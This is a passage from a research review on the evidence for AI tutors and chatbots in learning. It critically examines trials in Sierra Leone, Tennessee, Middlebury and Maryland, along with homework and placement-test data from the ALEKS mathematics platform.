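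It is also unclear how much of the 0.23 SD came from the chatbot. Students in the programme had extra English practice, a computer and a teacher's attention as well as Copilot, and the comparison group had none of these. Twelve after-school sessions with a teacher and a textbook would probably have raised English scores too. To measure Copilot's contribution, the researchers would have needed another group that attended the same sessions without it. The trial shows whether the whole programme is better than no programme, which a ministry might want to know, but not whether AI teaches English better than other uses of the same time.

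Jaiyeola's press article, *AI seen reducing students’ two-year work to six weeks*, reported the 0.31 SD gain as 1.5 to 2 years of normal progress. That conversion implies that an ordinary year of school raises scores by only about 0.15 to 0.21 SD. The number of years is therefore large mainly because pupils in low- and middle-income countries learn so little in a typical year. At the same rate, the English gain equals 1.1 to 1.5 years.

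Students who attended more sessions also scored higher, and ZME Science reported that the gains did not level off, so a longer programme may achieve more. But students decided how often to attend, so selection probably explains some of the link between attendance and scores.

World Bank analysts have since rerun the calculations, according to the bank's *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots* (2025). This makes a coding error unlikely, but it does not address what the comparison group lacked.

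### Sierra Leone: AI inside the timetable

Teachers in Sierra Leone used AI during regular mathematics lessons, so extra learning time is less likely to distort the comparison. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in 48 classes at 12 government-supported junior secondary schools in Port Loko District. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half of the classes to use Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot that mostly asks questions and seldom gives solutions. The other classes kept their ordinary lessons. All the teachers attended the same one-day training before they knew which classes would get the tool.

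Google was testing its own product and had an interest in a good result. The education organisation Fab AI led the evaluation. To guard against bias, the researchers registered the analysis in advance and hired an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, to write the tests and score them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. Half of the questions covered topics from the weeks of the trial and half covered broader mathematics, which made the test harder to teach to than one on a single lesson.

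Google asked teachers to use Guided Learning in two of the four weekly mathematics periods for eight weeks, or 12 hours in total. The teacher introduced the topic, and pupils worked in pairs on a shared device, one typing and the other taking notes. A class discussion and a summary followed. Teachers wrote the opening prompts for pupils to type, and Google set up the accounts so that pupils could use only the Guided Learning mode. Each school had a monitor who charged the devices and dealt with technical faults.

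Pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.258 SD higher on the final test, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The confidence interval for this intent-to-treat effect runs from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, so the true gain could be very small or very large. The estimate also depends on adjusting for earlier scores. Without that adjustment, the difference is 0.216 SD and not statistically significant. The adjustment is reasonable because the Gemini classes started about 0.17 SD behind, and each point of difference at the start predicted about 0.27 points at the end. This implies a correction of roughly 0.05 SD, close to the actual 0.04.

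The gain varied by starting score and by grade. Pupils with average mathematics scores at the start gained about 0.25 SD, those one SD above the average gained about 0.45, and those one SD below gained only about 0.06. Google acknowledges that the tool helped stronger pupils most and says it wants the opposite. More surprisingly, grade 8 classes gained about 0.35 SD, while grade 7 classes with Gemini did slightly worse than those without it. Only 16 of the 48 classes were in grade 7, so this difference may not recur elsewhere, but the average of 0.258 SD describes neither grade well.

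Google asked teachers to use Gemini for 12 hours. They averaged about 15, and some classes logged more than 24, the total for eight weeks of four 45-minute periods. Those classes must have used Gemini in nearly every mathematics lesson or found extra time for it, so additional hours may explain part of the gain here too.

Google also reports an effect of 0.380 SD for pupils who completed the 12 hours, but this figure probably overstates the benefit. The researchers calculated it by attributing the whole average gain to the 69% of pupils who reached 12 hours, which assumes that pupils with fewer hours gained nothing. They separately estimate a gain of 0.016 SD per hour of use, or about 0.19 SD for 12 hours.

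Pupils rarely asked Gemini for answers. Google classified 5% of their conversations, weighted by length, as attempts to get a solution. Students using GPT Base in Turkey sought solutions far more often, but the comparison is rough because Google used another Gemini model to classify the conversations and teachers had written many of the opening prompts. Among the pupils using Gemini, the share fell from 25% in the first week to about 1% in late November, which suggests that they got used to working without asking for solutions.

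Some of the effect may have come through the teachers. In group interviews, they said they had learned new ways to explain fractions and place value from Gemini. Several used it to prepare lessons, although Google had told them not to use it outside the designated lessons. Many taught both Gemini and comparison classes, so anything they learned probably helped the comparison pupils too and made the measured gain smaller.

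Ghahramani (2026) announced the results for Google in June, six months after the trial ended, in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*. Data collection had ended on 10 December 2025, five days after the last lesson, according to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry. The pupils had not been tested since, so it is unknown whether they kept their lead.

### Tennessee: the same software with and without AI

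Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) designed the trial in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* to measure what AI adds to software that a school could buy without it. The team included Alp Sungu, who had worked on both Turkish experiments. In March 2026, middle-school pupils in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee, spent one class period on NUMI, a mathematics practice platform that the team had built. All had instructional videos, practice problems, immediate feedback and worked solutions. Half, chosen at random, also had an AI tutor that offered a hint about the first step and led them through the problem after a mistake.

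The researchers also required a random half of the pupils in each group to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. They expected this rule to give pupils a reason to learn from the tutor, because a pupil who copied an answer would still face the next question. A week later, pupils took a four-question test without help. Two questions covered the topic they had practised and two covered another topic, so comparing the scores shows how much the practice had taught them.

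Among pupils under the three-in-a-row rule, those with the AI tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right after a mistake, but they took almost three minutes longer to reach their next correct answer. On the delayed test, the tutor made no clear difference overall. The most favourable result came from pupils under the rule, on the question matching the first exercise they had practised, which 40.2% answered correctly with the tutor and 37.0% without. If the tutor had no effect, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in 15, so this is only weak evidence of a benefit.

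During practice, the rule raised the share of pupils who got three answers in a row right by almost 29 percentage points, but those pupils did no better on a test a week later.

One class period is a weak test of any tutor, and four questions are a crude measure of learning. Practice without AI or the rule raised the chance of answering a matching question correctly by only about five percentage points. The result does not show whether an AI tutor would help over a term, but it does suggest that part of the gain in trials like the Nigerian one comes from time and structured practice, which schools can provide without AI. Walker, Fesler and colleagues, in a Stanford review of 52 causal studies published in November 2026, found that some gains lasted up to a week but that no study yet shows whether AI tools produce durable gains.

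### The 5 percent problem

The Sierra Leone pupils used the tool an unusual amount. Low use is more common, as Laurence Holt, an adviser at the XQ Institute, an American education organisation, described in Education Next's *The 5 Percent Problem*. In 2022, researchers at Khan Academy, a website for practising mathematics, reported a gain of 0.26 SD in a study of 99 American school districts, among the 4.7% of students who used the site as recommended, for at least 30 minutes a week. Holt found the same wording about recommended use in studies of three competing products, which reported gains of 0.14 to 0.22 SD and similarly low use.

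If the other 95.3% of students gained nothing, a 0.26 SD effect for the users would raise the district average by about 0.01 SD. Even this small rise assumes the site caused the users' gain. Students who practise mathematics every week without much pressure are probably more motivated, or have more committed teachers, and might have done as well with pencil and paper. In Washington, DC, the heaviest users of another platform, Zearn, were more likely to be white or Asian and to live in richer areas, but the Khan Academy study found no such pattern.

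So far, AI tutors have not solved this problem in ordinary American schools, though they were expected to be more engaging. Oreopoulos and Low ran a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, in which pupils who were behind in mathematics used Khan Academy and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during their daily remedial sessions. Khanmigo was one click away and gave hints instead of answers. Almost every pupil tried it, but the typical pupil sent it no messages on two-thirds of the days they practised, and messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Chalkbeat, an education news site, reported that many of the messages were off topic or tried to extract the answer.

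Pupils whose grades received the programme gained about 0.06 SD more over a school year than pupils in the comparison grades, who had their usual remedial lessons, often with other practice software. The gain rose to 0.08 SD in the second year. Oreopoulos and Low note that this is about what Khan Academy produces without AI, and conclude that the benefit probably came from regular practice. They cannot rule out that Khanmigo helped the pupils who did use it.

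Pupils in two other districts used an AI literacy tutor even less during a trial. They were supposed to have two 30-minute sessions a week but averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, according to LA School Report. Carly Robinson, one of the researchers, said in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) that pupils never came close to using the tutor enough for researchers to find out whether it works.

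Low use can therefore make a tool look worse or better than it is. An average effect near zero may mean that the tool does not teach, or only that hardly anyone opened it, while a large effect among heavy users may mean that the tool teaches well, or only that good students like it. Researchers can partly get around this by using the random assignment. Oreopoulos and Low did so to estimate that a full year of active participation had an effect of 0.14 SD. Because they did not simply compare keen pupils with reluctant ones, their figure is much more trustworthy than the 0.26 SD from Khan Academy's study.

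Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, prefers the estimate of 0.14 SD, and as the site's founder he has an obvious reason to. That estimate is right for a pupil who will attend every session, but a school district should expect something closer to the intent-to-treat effect of 0.06 to 0.08 SD, which is the average across all pupils offered the program. Likewise, the 0.258 SD from Sierra Leone is a fair estimate for schools that can reserve the lessons, train the teachers and keep a technician on site. If a ministry handed out Gemini accounts and did none of this, only the usual 5% of pupils might use them.

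### Designed tutors and ordinary chatbots

A student with ChatGPT at home is in a different situation from any student in these trials. In Sierra Leone, Google locked the pupils' accounts into Guided Learning, and at Harvard, Kestin wrote the lesson into PS2 Pal. The Nigerian students used a general-purpose chatbot, but they had a teacher in the room and no homework to hand in.

Supervised tutoring also replaces a different activity than unsupervised chatbot use does. In Sierra Leone, pupils used Gemini in place of some ordinary mathematics teaching, and the trial compared the two kinds of lesson. A student who has a chatbot write an essay misses the practice of writing it, so the relevant comparison is with a student who wrote the essay alone. An AI tutor can therefore be better than a lesson even if students learn less by using a chatbot for homework than by doing it themselves. Kestin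 and his colleagues make a similar distinction, arguing that unguided use of ChatGPT lets students finish assignments without thinking critically.

For the same reason, the harm from GPT Base in Turkey is not evidence against PS2 Pal or Guided Learning. The average effect of AI on students' learning depends on how much of their use resembles the supervised sessions and how much resembles copying. A trial in which researchers decide how students use AI cannot measure this balance.

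## Experiments with university students: essays, course practice and a built-in tutor

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, allowed students more choice than the supervised tutoring trials, in which researchers chose the tool and the material. They gave undergraduates at Middlebury College, in Vermont, an ordinary ChatGPT account, told them to work as they would on any college assignment, and then tested them without ChatGPT, immediately and again a week later. On average, the students with ChatGPT learned somewhat more. In a term-long trial at the University of Maryland, by contrast, grades fell in courses that had an AI study assistant, although few students ever opened it.

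### Two tests and two essays at Middlebury

In spring 2025, Contractor and Reyes recruited 211 students for a study they described only as research on learning. In each time slot, they randomly chose one of two computer rooms where students could use AI. Students put their phones away, and two proctors watched each room. Each student received one of three unfamiliar topics (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and had up to 35 minutes to read about it and write an essay of about 500 words. Everyone had an introductory text and the web. The AI group also had ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o. All the students then answered five multiple-choice questions without help.

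A week later, 205 of them came back. Contractor and Reyes gave them an unannounced test, with ten questions and a second essay on the same topic, and allowed no AI or other resources. Correct answers and good essays both earned tickets in a draw for $100 prizes, so students had a reason to learn the topic as well as to hand in a good essay.

| Outcome | Average without AI | Gain in the AI group | Probability of such a gap by chance |
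|---|---|---|---|
| Essay written with AI available | 5.5 out of 10 | 0.34 SD | 2% |
| Unaided test, same day | 56% correct | 0.28 SD | 2% |
| Unaided test, a week later | 50% correct | 0.21 SD | 7% |
| Unaided essay, a week later | 4.5 out of 10 | 0.24 SD | 8% |

About 70% of the AI group used ChatGPT, so these intent-to-treat effects are smaller than the effect of using it. Contractor and Reyes estimate that effect at 0.41 SD on the same day and 0.30 SD a week later. The tests were short, though, and the gain on the delayed test amounts to about four more correct answers for every ten students.

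The same-day gain is also partly suspect, because more of the AI group admitted in the exit survey to using unauthorised help on that test. The share was 1% in the control group and almost ten percentage points higher in the AI group. When Contractor and Reyes leave out the students who admitted it, the gain falls from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. In the second session, proctors caught nobody cheating and no student reported doing so, so the delayed test is the cleaner measure, although its result is less certain.

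The estimated gain on the delayed test shrank between drafts. In March 2026, Contractor and Reyes reported a gain of 0.25 SD on the same day and 0.27 SD a week later, so the gain did not seem to fade. In the October version, the delayed gain is about half the immediate one in percentage points, though the two estimates are too imprecise to tell apart. The experiment was run only once, so the change between drafts comes from the analysis. In every version, the AI group was ahead a week later, but it is less clear how quickly the lead fades.

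Students in another experiment gained about as much. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) randomly assigned 334 university students to prepare for a paid exam with either a textbook alone or a textbook and an AI tutor. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD. Students who could use it only after reading on their own did worse than those who had it throughout. Limits on a chatbot therefore don't always help, although they appeared to in the Turkish results.

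### Where the gain came from

Students with AI at Middlebury did not study longer than the control group, because nearly everyone used the full 35 minutes. The control group spent 53% of its time on writing and 44% on reading and searching. In the AI group, the writing share was about five percentage points lower and the reading and searching share about four points higher. Each difference amounts to less than two minutes, which seems too little to explain a gain of a quarter of a standard deviation. Students with AI probably learned more per minute, since 56% of them asked ChatGPT to explain a concept. The AI group also enjoyed the task slightly more.

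Contractor and Reyes explain the results with an economic model in which a student divides effort between research and writing. Both produce knowledge, but writing also produces the essay. A chatbot can raise the return on research by explaining things, and it can also write the essay. A student who accepts an AI-written essay no longer gets a better essay by knowing more or writing well, so they have less reason to put effort into research or writing. In the model, students who care more about the knowledge itself need a much better AI essay before they let AI write it for them.

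The payments at Middlebury rewarded knowledge directly, because students who had AI write their essay still had to answer the test questions themselves. Students in ordinary courses often face no test on the subject of their essays, so the model predicts more outsourcing there than in the experiment.

The students' own estimates of AI's effect were no more reliable than in Turkey. Those who worked without it thought it would have raised their score on the delayed test by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the measured effect of 3.9 points. Those who were allowed to use it were close, guessing 3 points.

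### Seven students who outsourced

A research assistant read the ChatGPT logs and sorted the students by how they used it. Of the 75 users, 46 used it only for learning support, 20 used it for both learning support and outsourcing, and 7 used it only for outsourcing. The other two talked to it about something else.

The seven wrote essays 1.5 SD better than the control group's, and a text detector classed 86% of their writing as AI-generated. A week later, their unaided essays were no better than the control group's, and their test scores were 0.24 SD lower. The learning-support group scored 0.24 SD above the control group on the same test. This is the result from the experiment that people are most likely to quote, and it is what one would expect if outsourcing removes the practice that produces learning.

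It is only exploratory, however. Access to ChatGPT was assigned at random, but the students chose how to use it, so selection may explain the pattern. The seven spent 15% less time on the task than the learning-support group, which may mean that they cared less about it from the start. Seven students are also far too few for a precise estimate, and the margin of error for their delayed test score runs from about 1 SD below the control group to 0.5 SD above it. The classification of users also changed. Contractor and Reyes put 32% of them in the outsourcing group in July, but 9% in October, when they used a separate category for mixed use.

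Experiments that randomly steer students towards one way of using the same chatbot are better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six. In four, students steered towards learning support scored 0.13 to 0.78 SD higher on later tests. The methods included required note-taking and a fixed sequence of prompts. In the fifth, written guidance led students to paste in fewer questions but did not raise exam scores. In the sixth, students using a tutor with built-in hints did no better than those using ChatGPT. The gains in the first four are relative to less careful use of AI, not to studying without it. In the Turkish experiment, one of those four, students using GPT Tutor scored 0.18 SD higher than those using GPT Base, but level with those using a textbook.

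### Brain recordings and a surprise test

News coverage of AI and learning has relied heavily on a study that did not later test participants' knowledge. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) recorded the electrical brain activity of 54 people from Boston-area universities while they wrote short essays. They were split into three groups of 18: one used ChatGPT, one a search engine and one no tool. Each person wrote three essays, in sessions spread over several months.

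The researchers used the recordings to estimate connectivity, meaning how strongly activity at one point on the scalp predicts activity at another. Connectivity was strongest in people who wrote without tools and weakest in those who used ChatGPT. After the first essay, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from what they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. People do not usually remember sentences they did not compose, so this difference is little evidence of whether the ChatGPT users had learned anything about the topic.

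The claim about lasting effects depends on a fourth session, to which only 18 people returned. Nine who had used ChatGPT in every earlier session wrote without it, and nine who had written unaided were given ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker brain connectivity than the no-tool group had reached by its third essay. Kosmyna and colleagues suggest that relying on AI builds up a "cognitive debt".

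Education researchers Vitomir Kovanović and Rebecca Marrone offered a simpler explanation in the online magazine The Conversation. By its third essay, the no-tool group had practised writing unaided under these conditions, while the former ChatGPT users were doing it for the first time. Practice alone could have produced the difference. Ruling this out would have required giving the ChatGPT group three unaided sessions too. In a formal comment on the paper, Stankovic and colleagues also criticised its small sample, its analysis of the recordings and inconsistencies in the reported results.

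Weaker connectivity during a task is not damage. Someone who has a machine write an essay does less composing, so a recording of their brain activity should look different. A comparison of two groups of nine people cannot show whether the brain works differently afterwards. The researchers themselves asked journalists not to use words such as "brain rot" or "damage".

André Barcaui, in *ChatGPT as a Cognitive Crutch* (2025), did test knowledge, and waited much longer than Contractor and Reyes. He randomly assigned 120 Brazilian undergraduates to study with ChatGPT or by traditional means, and gave them a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT group scored 57.5% and the other group 68.5%, a difference of 0.68 SD. Only 85 of the 120 students took the test, so part of the gap could be due to selection if the students who missed it differed between the groups. But it would be hard for selection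 alone to produce a gap this large, and a six-week delay is more relevant to a degree than a one-week delay.

Barcaui's result on delayed tests is therefore the opposite of the Middlebury one. The longer delay in Barcaui's experiment may be part of the reason, because the Middlebury gain may already have been fading after a week. The way the students worked may also have contributed, and two experiments are not enough to separate these explanations.

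### Maryland's study assistant

The University of Maryland tested an AI study assistant before offering it to all 40,000 of its students. According to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026), the provost asked Jing Liu, who directs an education research centre at the university, to run the trial. It took place in autumn 2025 with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose which of them would have the assistant.

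The assistant ran on GPT-4o inside the university's course website and used materials the instructor had selected. By default it answered questions directly. Instructors could switch it to a tutor mode that led students towards an answer, but only two had it on at the end of the term.

Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, report that final grades were 0.29 SD lower in classes with the AI tutor. In the closest comparison, between sections of the same course, they were 0.37 SD lower. Homework scores did not improve. Participation in online discussions, quizzes and assignments was 0.90 SD lower, and students were active on the course website on fewer days. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large among students whose parents had not been to college.

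However, only about 15% of the students who had the assistant ever opened it, and some 40% of those used it in only one session, as Bartanen (2026) notes in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* If the assistant had affected only its users, their grades would have had to fall by 0.37 ÷ 0.15, or about 2.5 SD, which would take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. The same calculation for participation gives 6 SD, which is not believable. Bartanen, a professor of education, finds so large an effect from so little use implausible, and thinks one could reasonably dismiss the findings for that reason alone.

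This trial was also the source of press reports in December 2026 that a tutor built for a class had lowered grades even among students who never used it. *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (L O L G O P, 2026), a newsletter article, links to the paper by Liu and colleagues and gives the same numbers of students and instructors. The claim about non-users follows almost directly from the figures. If 85% of students never opened the assistant and the average fell by a third of a standard deviation, most of the fall must have been among them.

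### How a tool could affect students who ignore it

Students who used the assistant could affect their classmates through class discussion. They were more likely than other students in the same classes to say that they asked their instructor fewer questions. If questions in class help everyone who hears them, the whole class loses some of that help when some students ask fewer. This effect should be small because so few students used the assistant.

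The assistant's mere availability could also have changed the class. The newsletter article suggests that having the assistant there made AI use seem expected or permitted, so students may have outsourced work to ChatGPT that they would otherwise have done themselves. Instructors received weekly statistics on use, and some may have left more of the explaining to the assistant.

The homework results are evidence against the idea that students turned to ChatGPT. If the Maryland assistant had encouraged more outsourcing, homework scores should have risen while exam scores fell, as in Turkey, but Liu and colleagues found null or negative effects on homework. The idea could still be right only if students in both groups were already using AI for homework, which is possible, since most students do.

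A more mundane explanation is that the two groups of instructors differed. The trial has 2,379 students, but the researchers randomised instructors, and there were only 30 of them. Suppose that average grades in sections of the same course differ between instructors with a standard deviation of 0.4 SD. Two groups of 15 instructors would then typically differ by about 0.15 SD by chance (0.4 × √(2/15)), so a gap of 0.29 SD would be unusual but not extraordinary. This is consistent with the paper's result for all courses, which is significant only at the 10% level.

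The fall in participation may have a similar cause. If an instructor sets fewer online quizzes, students will take part in fewer of them, whatever they think of AI. Final grades also depend on how each instructor marks, and if online participation counts towards the grade, grades can fall without any loss of knowledge. A common exam, taken without AI and marked by people outside the course, would have avoided most of these problems.

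The trial is therefore weak evidence that course assistants harm learning, but good evidence that adding one to a course website does not help much. Students asked for information, explanations or solutions in 74% of their requests, for practice or test preparation in 11%, and for feedback on their own work in under 1%. Liu and colleagues limit their findings to the assistant as the university set it up. Palmer (2026) reports in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that in October Maryland was still holding off on a wider release.

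Liu released the study alongside a more favourable one on Goblins, a mathematics practice site used in Arizona middle schools. Barshay reports that students who solved at least two problems a week on the site scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less. Unlike the Maryland figure, this one compares heavier and lighter users, so the gap may reflect differences between the students rather than an effect of the site.

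### Other courses

Smaller trials in single courses have mostly found no effect. At the University of Massachusetts Amherst, an economist taught two consecutive sections of the same course, encouraging 29 students to use AI with guidance and barring the other 28 from it. The AI section was more engaged and confident, but its exam scores and final grades were no different. With so few students, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.75 SD or larger, so it cannot rule out gains or losses as large as any found at Middlebury or Maryland. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning*, a conference paper from April 2026, also found no significant effect of an AI tutor in an introductory marketing course.

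The largest of the course trials had a better result, with AI improving learning. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers 47 courses taught by 42 instructors between spring 2025 and spring 2026. The researchers assigned 26 courses to use AI and 21 to go without it. The instructors designed the AI activities themselves, each for a particular teaching purpose. At Maryland, by contrast, instructors received a finished assistant, most left it on its default setting, and students could ignore it, as Tennessee pupils usually did with Khan Academy's chatbot.

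### Why the results differ

Time limits matter most for the Middlebury result. A session there raised the control group's scores by about 1 SD, and AI added 0.28 SD. If learning grew in proportion to time, a student with AI would learn as much in about 26 minutes as a student without it did in 33. A student who used AI to finish sooner than that would learn less than the student without it. Assuming proportional growth is a simplification, but students outside a laboratory do want to save time, as many told Stephenson and Armstrong. For much the same reason, Contractor and Reyes say their findings do not imply that wide use of AI will raise learning overall.

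Time limits and supervision cannot explain why the Middlebury and Turkish results differ, however, because both experiments had a fixed period of study, staff in the room and rewards for both the practice work and the test. The tasks were different. Turkish students practised the same kind of problem they would meet in the exam, so copying an answer removed the practice they needed. At Middlebury, the test asked about facts and mechanisms, which a student can learn by reading a good explanation. Writing the essay prepared students less directly for this test, so they lost less by getting help with the writing. GPT Base's frequent mistakes may have added to the Turkish loss.

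The same reasoning suggests that AI will do more harm in subjects where students learn by doing. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had an AI assistant scored substantially worse on a later test without it.

The students also differed. Middlebury is a selective college, and its volunteers had an average grade of 3.68 out of 4. In the July draft, gains tended to be larger among students with higher grades and admission test scores. Students who already learn well may ask a chatbot better questions and be more interested in the answers. Contractor and Reyes found no clear link between students' grades and whether they used ChatGPT, so the larger gains would have to come from how they used it.

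## Homework records from a mathematics platform before and after ChatGPT

In most experiments on AI and learning, researchers choose the task, the time limit or the tool, whereas homework software records what students do outside experiments. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) analysed ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform used in American schools and colleges. After ChatGPT's release, high-school and college students spent less and less time on problems that are easy to paste into a chatbot. New college students also did worse on such problems in supervised tests. The records do not show whether anyone used AI, so the evidence depends on comparing these problems with others that are harder to paste.

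### Word problems and graph problems

More than four million students use McGraw Hill's mathematics platform, ALEKS, each year, according to FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*. The platform estimates what each student knows and chooses what they should learn next. Rismanchian and colleagues used 3.2 million records, from mid-2015 to autumn 2025, of how long students took to learn a topic in courses from grade 5 to College Algebra. McGraw Hill added no generative AI to the lessons or placement tests in this period, so a new AI feature in them cannot explain the changes in learning time.

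A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy the answer back. Graph problems take more work, because the student has to upload a screenshot and then draw the graph with the platform's tools. If students outsource their homework, time on word problems should fall after ChatGPT's release relative to time on graph problems. If they learn less as a result, their unaided scores on word problems should also fall relative to their scores on graph problems. This difference-in-differences design compares types of problem instead of groups of people.

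Suppose, with invented numbers, that students' average times changed like this:

| Type of problem | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 240 seconds | 180 seconds | 0.75 |
| Graph problems | 300 seconds | 270 seconds | 0.90 |

Time on word problems fell by 25%, from 240 seconds to 180, but students also became 10% faster on graph problems, perhaps because the website loads more quickly. Without ChatGPT, students would presumably have become 10% faster on word problems too, taking 216 seconds. ChatGPT's estimated effect is therefore a reduction of 36 seconds, or 17%.

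Rismanchian and colleagues make the same comparison for hundreds of topics at once, using logarithms so that ratios become differences:

log(time) = topic effect + quarter effect + β × (1 for word problems, 0 for graph problems) × (quarters since ChatGPT's release)

The topic effect removes lasting differences in difficulty, and the quarter effect removes anything that changed all problems equally. β is then the extra change in word problems per quarter.

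One of the researchers sorted 100 of the problems into the two types by hand. An AI model matched 86% of those classifications and then classified the rest. Random sorting mistakes would make the two types look more alike and the measured effect smaller.

### How much less time students spent

For college students, β was −0.0284, a fall of about 2.8% per quarter, which compounds to 26.9% over eleven quarters. The table shows the results by age, all relative to graph problems.

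| Students | Change in time on word problems after eleven quarters | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1% | −11% to +9% |
| Middle school | −9% | −15% to −2% |
| High school | −31% | −37% to −25% |
| College Algebra | −27% | −34% to −19% |

Rismanchian and colleagues suggest that older students reduced their time more because they do more of their work alone, with less oversight. This explanation fits the figures, but the estimate for grade 5 is too imprecise to rule out a change among those pupils. The RAND survey found that many middle-school pupils use AI for homework, so they may use it in other ways or may have started later.

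The 27% and 31% are estimates for the end of the period. A simple comparison of the average gap before and after ChatGPT's release gives falls of 10% for college students and 14% for high-school students. According to FutureEd, average time per word problem fell from about four minutes to under three, and the researchers think a minority of students who spend only seconds on each problem pull the average down.

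That minority could be small, because an average of logarithms gives a lot of weight to very short times. Suppose an ordinary attempt takes 240 seconds and a pasted one takes 20. If students pasted one attempt in eight and the other attempts took as long as before, the average logarithm would fall by 1/8 × log(12), or 0.31, which is the whole decline among college students.

Spending less time on a problem does not necessarily mean learning less, because a good explanation could help a student solve it sooner. The students with ChatGPT at Middlebury probably learned more per minute. But Rismanchian argues that using AI as a tutor should take students longer, as it did in the Tennessee trial.

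ALEKS's placement test gives better evidence that students had not simply become more efficient. More than 400 American colleges use it to decide which mathematics course a new student should start in, and students take it either at a supervised test centre or at home. Across 12.2 million response times, unsupervised students' times on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to times on graph problems. For supervised students the change was zero, with a margin of about three percentage points either way. If students had become more efficient at word problems, they would have been quicker at the test centre too.

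### Scores with and without supervision

New students usually take the placement test at home, practise on ALEKS and then retake the test. Colleges use the second score, so Rismanchian and colleagues analysed answers from that attempt between mid-2020 and the end of 2025. The platform normally chooses questions to suit each student, which could distort a comparison over time, so they used only the one question in 30 that it picks at random.

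In supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer on a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems over eleven quarters. For a student with an 80% chance of being right (odds of 4 to 1), a fall of that size would reduce the chance to 75% (3 to 1). Multiplying the logarithm of the odds ratio by 0.55, a standard conversion, gives a loss of roughly 0.16 SD, close to the 0.19 SD lost by the GPT Base group in Turkey.

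FutureEd reports a much larger loss, from about 80% correct to about 60%, and describes it as a 25% reduction in the odds, but that fall would cut the odds by more than 60%. These percentages seem to be raw yearly averages, whereas the model compares the same questions over time and subtracts the change on graph problems, so five points is the better estimate.

The result on learning is also uncertain. Although the homework data contain millions of records, this result comes from 6,698 answers to 66 questions over 22 quarters, on average fewer than five answers per question per quarter. The margin of error runs from a 2% to a 43% fall in the odds. In the main analysis, a gap this large would arise by chance 3.7% of the time. The researchers also shuffled the labels "word problem" and "graph problem" at random 1,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce such a gap. It did so in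 5.6% of cases, or 2.7% when they shuffled labels only among questions of similar difficulty.

In unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer on word problems rose by 85% relative to graph problems, enough to raise a student's chance of success from 80% to about 88%. The obvious explanation is that students used chatbots during the test. A college that looked only at these scores would conclude that new students had become better at word problems.

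### Other reasons the two types might diverge

Difference-in-differences assumes that the two types of problem would have changed in parallel without ChatGPT. The test data pass the researchers' checks of this assumption, but the homework times do not. Before ChatGPT, college students were already slowing down on word problems relative to graph problems, by about 0.7% a quarter. Adjusting for this upward trend increases the estimated fall in relative time after ChatGPT to 36% for college and 37% for high school. But Rismanchian and colleagues note that the earlier changes look partly cyclical, so relative times could have fallen without AI. They base their main causal claims on the supervised tests and treat the homework times as supporting evidence.

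Most of Rismanchian and colleagues' other checks support the result. Leaving out the pandemic quarters hardly changes the estimates, and assuming that the effect began later in 2023 makes them somewhat larger. However, when they used a resampling method for data with few independent groups, the effects on homework times and unsupervised test times were not significant. They argue that the method breaks down on data like these, which is plausible because their other methods all give clear results, but they admit that they cannot fully rule out a problem with the test times.

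A general decline in students' ability would have lowered scores on both types of problem, but scores on graph problems held steady. The comparison cannot rule out a change that affected only word problems, such as weaker reading. Rismanchian and colleagues reply that no such change would both lower supervised scores and raise unsupervised ones. That is true of a single cause, but weaker reading could have lowered supervised scores while chatbots raised unsupervised ones. The records are of limited help in excluding this because the scores begin in mid-2020, only two and a half years before ChatGPT could have affected them. Colleges may also have changed which students they supervise.

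The method measures only the loss relative to graph problems. It understates the total harm if relying on chatbots has made students worse at graph problems too, and overstates it if students spend the time they save on extra graph practice. The comparison will also become less useful as AI improves, because AI agents that control a web browser could draw the graphs too. The gap between the two types of problem would then shrink even if students were outsourcing more.

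The data also don't connect a particular student's homework to that student's test, because the homework times and the placement scores come from different groups of students. *Evidence of Students Resorting to GenAI*, an April 2026 conference paper on the same platform, provides a partial link. Retention in later checks fell by more than 5% on the tenth of problem types where students had sped up most, compared with under 0.5% on the rest. This is a pattern across problem types, so it doesn't show whether the students who sped up most were the ones who retained less.

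ALEKS treats a correct answer as a sign that the student has mastered the topic, so a student who pastes answers may move on to material they are not ready for. Some of the loss could come from moving on too early as well as from the missed practice.

Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, and other researchers have to request the data. The company had little to gain from the findings, since they imply that unsupervised scores on its own placement test are inflated. Walker and colleagues include the study among the 32 new papers that met their standard for strong causal evidence.

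### Chat logs and who holds them

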